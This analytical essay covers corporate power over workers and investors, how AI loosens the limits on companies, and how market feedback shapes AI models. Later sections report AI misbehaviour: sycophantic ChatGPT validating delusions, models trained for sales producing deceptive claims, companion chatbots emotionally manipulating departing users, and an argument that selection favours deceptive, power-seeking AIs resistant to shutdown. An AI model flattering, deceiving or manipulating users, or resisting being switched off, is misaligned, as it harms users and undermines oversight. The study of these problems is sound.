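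The British drivers whose pay held up tended to accept slightly more trips, which also seems to conflict with Kala's result. Both findings could be right, because a driver who accepts nearly every trip may earn less on each one but wait less between them.

Uber has responded to similar criticism by saying that drivers "have full control" over which trips they take, according to the San Francisco Public Press. This is a fair response to the claim that the app forces people to drive. But if Kala is right, the algorithm offers drivers less when they are more willing to work.

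Apps can also steer drivers with warnings and small bonuses. One driver interviewed for *Beyond Riding* (2025) described warnings against using the "last ride" setting too often. He thought platforms send them because the setting makes the supply of drivers less predictable. Another said that drivers sometimes skip toilet breaks to earn a small bonus. Interviews like these don't show how many drivers respond in this way.

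Changing an app can also benefit drivers. In February 2024 Lyft, Uber's main American rival, guaranteed drivers in some cities at least 70 per cent of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. Li, Liu and Sundararajan (2026), in *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, studied 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. Drivers increased their weekly hours for Lyft by 8.6 to 33.3 per cent, depending on the estimation method, and earned more per hour. Passengers booked more rides, and Lyft's own earnings did not fall.

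Lyft steered its drivers here too, but left them better off. Drivers who also worked for other apps responded most, so Lyft probably took some of the extra hours from rivals. If Uber had made the same offer, Lyft might have gained much less.

The company itself is the best candidate for what steers people in these cases. Managers chose the pay system, but no manager decides what a driver in Leeds gets for a particular trip, and no manager seems to keep the savings at Uber's expense. Uber writes the contract and can vary the pay on every trip using records that drivers cannot normally see. It has this control even if, as a defender of the contract view could reply, drivers agreed to the terms and shareholders ultimately gain.

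### Employers' power to hold down wages

Any employer can pay less than a worker's output is worth if few workers would leave over it. Economists call this monopsony power. Suppose a company pays ten workers £100 a day and has to offer £101 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the new worker costs £101 plus a £1 raise for each of the other ten, or £111 in total. The company will hire the worker only if he or she adds at least £111, so the worker can receive as little as 91 per cent of what he or she produces. In general, the most profitable wage is

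value of the last worker's output × e/(1 + e)

where e is the percentage by which the workforce grows when the company raises pay by 1 per cent. In the example e is 10. If e is 2, workers get only two-thirds of the value they add.

Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022) that workers at the average American manufacturing plant receive about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generate. They inferred this from how plants combine labour with other inputs, so the estimate depends on their model of production. Hospital mergers provide more direct evidence. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that wages grew more slowly for workers such as nurses, whose skills are hard to use in other industries, after mergers that greatly reduced the number of competing employers. They found no measurable slowdown for cleaners and canteen staff, who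 could easily work elsewhere.

Some employers also use contracts to restrict workers' ability to leave. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. When Oregon banned such clauses for most low-paid hourly workers in 2008, those workers' wages rose by 2 to 3 per cent on average, according to Michael Lipsitz and Evan Starr.

Workers may also stay because they don't know what they could earn elsewhere. In German surveys, Simon Jäger and colleagues found that workers at low-paying companies wrongly believed other employers would pay them about the same. Their employers benefit from this belief but usually did nothing to create it, so it is weaker evidence of steering than a non-compete clause. High turnover doesn't prove that workers have good alternatives. Thousands of people left Wells Fargo's branches every year, but the bank could keep its targets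 because others were willing to take their jobs.

Low wages mostly benefit a company's owners, although managers may benefit too. Workers do consent to these jobs, as the contract view holds, but how much their consent shows about their interests depends on their other options.

### Meeting earnings targets

Managers also steer investors, above all through the profits they report each quarter. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). Eighty per cent said they would cut spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Fifty-five per cent said they would delay a new project even if this slightly reduced the company's long-term value, and 78 per cent would give up some value to make profits look smoother.

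The executives mostly said they did this to keep investors' trust and support the share price. They also cared about their own reputations and careers, which they rated as more important than bonuses.

These answers describe what executives say they would do, but there is some evidence that they do it. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023), Stephen Terry found that research spending grew more slowly at companies that barely met analysts' profit forecasts than at others, and that chief executives who barely missed the forecasts earned less. Terry also pointed out that pressure to meet forecasts can be useful, because it stops managers from overspending on projects they like.

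No single party is clearly doing the steering here. Investors reward smooth, predictable profits, and managers produce them at some cost to those same investors. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because an executive who stopped smoothing profits would look worse than rivals who continued. The pressure therefore comes from the market as much as from any one company.

Responsibility for outright deception is easier to assign. Wells Fargo told investors how many products it sold to each household and presented the figure as evidence of its success. The SEC (2020), which regulates American financial markets, alleged that Tolstedt endorsed this figure from 2014 to 2016 although unused and unauthorised accounts had inflated it. She later agreed to pay $3 million to settle the case. In this case the managers steered investors, and the bank paid $500 million towards compensating them.

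### Founders who keep control

Shareholders can normally replace a board that works against them, but some founders prevent this by giving their own shares extra votes. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only about 9 per cent of the shares for half of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13 per cent of Meta and controls about 60 per cent of the votes. The shares Snap sold when it went public in 2017 carried no votes.

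Such a founder is in the jet buyer's position, but with a smaller stake and no risk of dismissal. In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie examined American companies with two classes of shares. The more insiders' votes exceeded their financial stake, the more the chief executive earned and the more often the company made acquisitions that lowered its value. But a founder whom nobody can dismiss can also ignore quarterly targets and invest for the long term.

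Meta's spending on virtual reality shows how far this freedom extends. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had fallen steeply, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged the company to cut its staff by a fifth and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the project. Meta dismissed 11,000 people within weeks and announced another 10,000 job cuts the following March. But its virtual reality division's losses grew from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. Investors apparently influenced Zuckerberg's staffing decisions, but they could not make him give up a project he believed in. In a company like this, the founder's goals are often more informative than the company's.

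### When investors steer the company

Where shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, investors with a small stake can change a company's course. In 2021 the investment fund Engine No. 1 held about 0.02 per cent of the oil company ExxonMobil and wanted it to prepare for lower demand for oil. Three of the fund's candidates won seats on the board because much larger shareholders voted for them.

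Investors often don't use this power. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reports that in April 2017 an influential adviser to shareholders recommended voting against 12 of Wells Fargo's 15 directors. All 15 kept their seats. Someone who owns a tiny part of a bank gains little from studying how its directors behaved, the problem Berle and Means described.

An owner who buys the whole company does not face that problem. Atul Gupta and colleagues studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. After allowing for possible differences in which patients chose these homes, they estimated that private equity ownership raised deaths among short-stay patients by 11 per cent. The homes also employed fewer nurses. A nursing home usually keeps its building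 and many of its employees when it is sold, so the new owners most likely caused these changes.

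## What limits companies, and how AI changes the limits

Companies can do many things that no single person can, but their dependence on people limits them. A company can only think as well and as fast as its staff and managers allow. Governments and customers can punish it, and it has to close if nobody will work for it. AI could weaken all these limits, though probably not at the same speed.

### What groups of people can do

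In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could be more intelligent than people, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence combines many smaller minds and is best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

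Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. Bostrom, however, reserved that term for systems far more powerful than any existing organisation. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have discovered general relativity.

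Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reached a similar conclusion. Specialists broaden a company's abilities. Experts on engines, aerodynamics and structures can together design a rocket that none of them could design alone, but the company is no better at aerodynamics than its best aerodynamicist. When a task doesn't divide into parts, as in many strategy games, a company can do little better than hire the best player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game in which anyone on the internet could vote on his opponent's moves.

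### Why bigger teams have only slightly better ideas

Miles used a simple model to show how much a company gains by asking more people for ideas. The quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The company collects one idea from each of n people and keeps the best. On average, the quality of that idea is

100 + 20 × m

where m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for 2 people, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best idea therefore scores about 111 with 2 people, 150 with 100 and 165 with 1,000. The first 100 people add 50 points, and the next 900 add only 15. In the video Miles gave lower figures of about 107, 125 and 135, which would fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12 rather than 20, but returns diminish either way.

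Miles thought that even this was too optimistic, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. To add both problems to the model, suppose that half of the variance in quality comes from things colleagues share, such as training, and that managers judge the quality of each idea with errors that have a standard deviation of 20.

| People asked | Best idea, if ideas are independent and managers judge perfectly | Idea chosen, if people think alike and managers misjudge |
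|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 105 |
| 10 | 131 | 113 |
| 100 | 150 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 126 |

With both problems, a company that asks 1,000 people does worse than an ideal company that asks 10.

AI makes it easy to generate many suggestions, but this may help less than expected, because a thousand answers from one AI system probably resemble each other more than answers from a thousand people would. A company gains more if AI raises the average quality of its suggestions. In the ideal version of the model, a system whose typical idea scores 150 is worth as much as a team of 100 people.

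Managers' judgement would still limit companies. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake, but that more or less won the game. Miles pointed out that a company made up of Go players would never have played it, because the others would have rejected it even if someone had suggested it. Companies can avoid this problem when they can test an idea easily. For example, they can use an A/B test to choose a web page without any manager understanding why it works. The limit matters most for decisions that a company cannot try out first, such as a merger.

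Adding more minds may also fail for organisational reasons. In the discussion below the reading guide, a commenter, apparently Phil Goetz, reported that significant scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, since researchers can read only so many papers and miss new discoveries. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. If Goetz was right, a company that added a million AI researchers would also need a better way to find out which of them had discovered something.

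### How fast a company can react

Companies get a lot of work done but are slow to respond to anything new. Miles compared them to sending a disk by post, which delivers a huge amount of data but takes days to arrive. A thousand people can quickly add up a long list of numbers by splitting it between them, but they cannot speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before.

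A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but only because the company worked out months earlier where to put staff and what they should do. Miles thought this slow planning was a big part of what keeps companies under control, because even governments can sometimes act before a company has adjusted.

He deliberately assumed that companies use no AI, to keep the comparison simple. That assumption no longer holds, but the remaining human steps still slow a company down. If people's steps take up a fraction h of the time a task needs, and AI does everything else k times faster, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

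1/(h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a company takes ten days to respond to a rival's price cut. Staff spend eight days analysing it, and managers take two days to read the analysis and decide. If AI does the analysis 100 times faster, the company responds in just over two days. Speeding up the analysis further would barely help, because the managers account for nearly all of the remaining delay. A company in a hurry would then save the most time by letting AI make the decision as well.

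AI developers have gone furthest in using AI to do their own work. Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to a stock market filing reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Yet Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

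Both figures can be right. If coding had taken up less than about half of the time, writing code 45 times faster would not make research twice as fast. The rest of the work includes choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what the results mean. More code also does not necessarily mean more progress, since engineers may now write programs they would not have bothered with before.

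People still make many of the choices about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people used Claude to write software. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject better, so expertise was still valuable.

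But AI is improving at planning too. Anthropic gave Claude difficult moments from real research sessions and compared its choice of next step with a human researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to go further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

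### Laws, taxes and customers

Governments limit companies by banning some conduct, making companies pay for the harm they cause and taxing what they earn. Customers can also limit companies by buying elsewhere. These limits have sometimes worked very well, even against powerful industries.

American oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and this remained legal for decades despite doctors' warnings that lead was poisonous. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce it gradually. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, sued and lost. By 1986 the limit was a tenth of a gram per gallon, and ten years later leaded petrol was illegal for cars. In national health surveys, the average level of lead in young children's blood fell from about 15 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to less than 1 in the 2010s. Lead also disappeared from food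 cans and new house paint, but petrol was a major source. Customers could not have achieved this by themselves, because drivers who bought unleaded petrol still breathed everyone else's fumes.

Companies can also use their money to weaken such limits. Many governments let people file simple tax returns online for free. In 2002, after lobbying by companies including Intuit, which makes the tax program TurboTax, the US tax agency promised not to build such a service in exchange for the companies offering free filing to most taxpayers. Few of those who qualified used it. In 2019, journalists at ProPublica found that Intuit had hidden its free version from search engines while advertising another "free" product that charged many of its users. The Treasury's inspector general estimated that more than 14 million people who qualified for free filing may have paid that year. Intuit later paid $141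 million to settle with all 50 states, without admitting wrongdoing. The tax agency opened its own service in 2024, despite the industry's opposition, and dropped it after two tax seasons.

AI makes slow regulation a bigger problem. Refiners took years to change how they made petrol, so a rule that took years to write could still fit what they were doing when it took effect. A company that uses AI to redesign its prices or contracts every day could go through many versions before a regulator finishes investigating the first. Regulators can use AI to investigate faster, but courts and legislatures also have human steps that are hard to remove and that people may want to keep.

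AI could also deprive regulators of witnesses. Much of the case against Amazon came from employees who had objected in writing and could testify about what their managers knew. AI systems might carry out a harmful policy without objecting. But they can leave complete records of their work, which would help investigators if companies were required to keep them.

Tax revenue also depends on human work. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall largely on wages, bring in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, while taxes on company profits bring in about a tenth. If profits replaced wages, the government would have to tax companies or their owners much more heavily to raise the same amount, and at the same time those companies would have more money to spend on lobbying.

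AI might help customers. In Gabaix and Laibson's printer example, hiding the price of ink is profitable only if more than a quarter of buyers are naive. An AI assistant that worked out the full cost of every printer could bring the share of naive buyers below a quarter. But this requires an assistant that works for the buyer. If a printer seller supplies the assistant or pays for its recommendations, buyers may be no better informed than before.

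### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching argument about companies and AI concerns their need for workers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
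2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful conduct, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion.
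6. If this goes far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

People in rich countries can easily buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because customers have earned money that the coffee shop wants. Nobody in this chain has to care about anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy and payments for labour about 60 per cent, so the people the economy serves are largely the people who work in it. If AI did the work, companies would have much less reason to serve people who had nothing to sell.

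States have depended on people in a similar way. Governments that needed taxpayers, soldiers and skilled workers had reasons to educate their citizens and give them a political say. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have fewer such reasons.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative version, an economy might grow from 100 to 1,000 while workers' income grows from 60 to 100. Workers are then two-thirds richer, but 90% of the economy's income goes elsewhere and may pay for things they do not want. In the absolute version, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford even necessities. Rising wages would not rule this out, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and then collapse before it has taken over all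 of them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" predicts that competition will push companies to reduce human supervision, because those that insist on close supervision will fall behind. Decision-makers who resist will "eventually be displaced by those who do not". Evidence from manufacturing suggests that this could take a long time, since unproductive companies often survive for years. But managers can copy their rivals long before they face bankruptcy, and AI could create much larger cost differences than economists have measured in factories. Most companies would then adopt AI because their managers feared falling behind, and few would have to fail.

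### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) had already made an evolutionary version of the argument. Hendrycks expected companies to use many AI systems, copy the ones that worked best and abandon the others. Competition would favour systems with weak constraints, because a system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it. After many rounds of this selection, the most common systems would be deceptive, power-seeking and hard to switch off.

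Software meets Yudkowsky's conditions for cumulative selection much better than companies do, because its copies can be exact and a new generation need not take years. But people decide which systems to copy, as farmers decide which animals to breed, and farmers have mostly bred cattle to be tamer. A company that discovers its AI system has been stealing from it will not buy another. Selfish behaviour at the owner's expense should therefore spread only if owners cannot detect it or depend on the system too much to replace it. Selection is more likely to spread behaviour that benefits the owner and harms somebody else, because the company then has no reason to stop it.

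### How much companies still need workers

If companies already need people less, workers' share of income should be falling, and in the United States it is. Workers received 52.8 per cent of business income in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). On a different measure, pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). That would make 2026 the first year in records going back to 1929 in which workers received less than half.

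Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before modern AI existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) traces the business measure from a peak of 66.2 per cent in late 1960. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says the recent productivity gains also largely predate the AI boom, and credits them to ordinary automation, investment and companies' restraint in hiring. A post on Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier falls.

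Technology may still be part of the reason labor's share of income has fallen. Garga and Olivei (2026), in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, found that it helps explain the recent decline across industries. They found less evidence that companies had simply gained market power, though technology may have given some of them that power. Accounting also explains part of the decline, because many doctors, lawyers and consultants own the firms they work in and now take as business profit what would once have counted as pay. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* describes an estimate that this shift accounts for about a third of the decline.

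AI can also reduce workers' share of income without replacing any of them. Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that data centres are absorbing money that would otherwise have gone into building houses and factories. A data centre employs very few people for its cost, so demand for workers falls and wages grow more slowly. He doubts that this will cause mass unemployment.

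The falling share therefore fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, but it is weak evidence that AI is already making people unnecessary. Better evidence would be companies in many industries, not just software, that keep growing for years while their staff and total wages shrink.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the companies. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheap copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over.

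This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own nothing could still lose it. Garga and Olivei point out that capital is spread far more unevenly than wages. Davidson agrees that wealth and power would probably become highly concentrated. He thinks that if researchers learn to make AI do what its owners want, the total disempowerment of humanity is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues other goals. He finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control when they could ask honest, very capable AI systems for warnings and so few of them would have to agree to slow down.

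Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI system that understood their interests might serve them better than they serve themselves. That depends on whose interests the system serves. A company's AI might obey the company perfectly and still be bad for its customers.

He also set out the best case he could for the opposing view. In this scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones compete for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down bad news, so companies invest less in honesty. People who distrust AI use it less and fall behind those who use it more, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing. Eventually AI systems spend much of the world's wealth on things of no value to anyone. All this happens without any AI scheming, because companies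 keep giving customers what they choose, as social media companies already do.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *Gradual Empowerment?*, asks when humans were ever in control. He argues that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society united against him, but this hardly ever happens because people do not coordinate that closely. He sees no reason why AI systems in China and America would collude against people either. Since developers can copy advanced models cheaply, he expects the models to have many owners and checks and balances to last.

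But Kulveit and colleagues do not assume collusion. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960 without any collusion among farmers, because each farmer separately found a tractor cheaper. Having many competing owners would not have saved the horses. Cowen's point about human ownership is more helpful, and it supports Davidson's, because people, unlike horses, can own businesses and vote.

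Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but few ways people notice and fight back. Jedlička expects social conflict to begin early, perhaps before the technology is ready, because people act on what they expect. For example, a bank can fail simply because its customers expect it to.

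Davidson similarly thinks a slow problem leaves time to respond, and people will understand it better once it has begun. But people may lose some of their means of responding while they wait. A strike hurts a company only while it needs the strikers' work, and a boycott only while it needs the boycotters' money. Voting doesn't depend on having a job, so it may remain effective after strikes and boycotts stop working, if governments keep respecting the results.

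## How market feedback enters the training of AI models

AI developers train their models partly on people's reactions, so a model can learn to flatter if people approve of flattery, even when nobody at the company wants it to. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of ChatGPT largely because the people who tried it seemed to like it, and withdrew it within days.

### How feedback changes a model

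A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This makes it fluent but not very helpful, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

People can't score millions of answers by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and the developer adjusts it until its scores fit the raters' choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

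1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If one answer scores one point higher than another, raters should therefore prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Developers can also replace the human raters with AI models that judge answers against written rules.

Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, because it might otherwise find strange answers that fool the reward model. If the training works perfectly, the new probability of each answer is proportional to

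old probability × exp(r/b)

where b is the strength of the penalty. Suppose b is 1, a model flatters people in 10 per cent of its answers, and those answers score one point more than the rest. Training raises the share of flattering answers to 23 per cent. A three-point advantage would raise it to 69 per cent. Market selection follows the same arithmetic, since a company's new share of an industry is proportional to its old share times its growth. But a model can go through this change in a single training run.

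Developers usually combine several scores when training a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like the answer. The weight given to each score can decide which answer is rated higher overall. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for accuracy and 6 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If users' ratings make up a fraction w of the total and accuracy makes up the rest, the candid answer gets 8 − 2w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. If w started at zero, three changes that each added 0.15 would together be enough to make training favor flattery, though none would be enough alone.

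### Where commercial signals enter

A developer can put a commercial signal directly into the reward, for example by counting how often users press a thumbs-up button. A shop could reward its chatbot for each sale.

Market feedback can also enter after training, when the developer runs an A/B test to choose between finished versions. Suppose staff make four versions of a model and release the one that brings the most people back the next day. None of the four was trained on return visits, but the developer has selected for return visits, and the next round of training starts from the winner. Companies select their web pages and phone menus the same way, and the staff who pick the winner don't need to know why it won.

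OpenAI pays attention to return visits. A spokesperson said these visits show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times. They often do, but people also return to things they would rather use less, as the experiments on social media found.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

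OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

In its longer account, OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

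Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its written rules discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. It gave the good test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and released the new version, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

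The New York Times investigation suggests that the warning was clearer than this. According to The Decoder's summary of it, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version won the A/B tests because users returned more often, and return rates had become a key measure of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that this version was too sycophantic to release.

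By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Amazon, by contrast, kept its Prime sign-up page for years after staff objected. One likely reason is that ChatGPT's users could see the flattery and complain about it, whereas people who joined Prime by accident often didn't know they had. If the flattery had been milder, it might have lasted much longer.

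OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. These changes let testers' judgement override A/B test results, but they do not remove users' ratings from training.

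### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model for commercial success makes it deceptive. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. A third model simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two versions of each message and chose one.

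El and Zou trained the models on the winning messages and discarded the losers. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or harmful content. With the second method, the percentage of messages it flagged changed as follows:

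| Type of content | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

Nine of the ten figures rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The trained models also won somewhat more often, at best beating the original model in 57.5 per cent of contests, where 50 per cent would be a tie. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

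The paper's summary makes the link between higher sales and deception look more consistent than it was. The summary pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced that sales increase, in Llama, raised deception by only 5.7 per cent. Qwen's sales barely improved with either method, yet its misleading claims rose by 40 to 57 per cent. Some of the deception may therefore come from retraining itself rather than from changes that helped the models sell.

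The simulated customers also never received the products. A real buyer who finds that the case isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review, so a company that trained on sales minus returns might get a more honest model. Voters and social media readers have no such simple way to check the claims they see.

### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extra features, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and said it was leaving.

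Five of the apps answered with emotional manipulation 37.4 per cent of the time on average. Typical replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the chatbot by going. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, never used emotional manipulation. It focuses on mental health and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

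The difference suggests that manipulative farewells are avoidable, but the audit does not show where they came from. Developers might have written them into the instructions, or selected for them by testing what keeps people chatting. A model could also have learned them from romantic fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. On average, people stayed another 16 seconds after an ordinary farewell, but 98 seconds if the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. They also sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. The people who got this reply were curious, but they did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than the others did. A second experiment found that the reply worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen.

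In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 out of 100 for a neutral farewell and 74 for one in which the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm. The promise of one more thing, the most effective tactic, averaged 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral farewell. Companies may therefore lose customers if they use crude manipulation, but not if they use the kind that works best.

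### What users like and what helps them

More flattery does not necessarily make users like an assistant more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective one and two sycophantic ones. The objective assistant got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and users trusted it less than the ordinary one. But the sycophantic assistants got no better ratings than the ordinary one, and people chatted for about as long with all four. A developer that followed these ratings would avoid making its assistant more objective, but would have no reason to make it more flattering.

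Flattery can also mislead people without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an assistant that picks examples to fit what the user already believes. Suppose someone thinks a rule allows only even numbers up to 100, when it actually allows every whole number up to 100. The assistant gives five correct examples, all of them even. If the user thinks the examples are random, each one is twice as likely under their theory as under the true rule, so a user who starts out 50 per cent confident should end up 97 per cent confident. Five random examples would almost certainly have included an odd number and refuted the theory. In the paper's experiment, people who used an ordinary GPT model became more confident over three rounds without getting closer to the truth.

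The effects on people's relationships take longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including one study that lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, people who used a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions. Yet when participants could choose a style of AI, most chose the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

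### Advertising in chatbots

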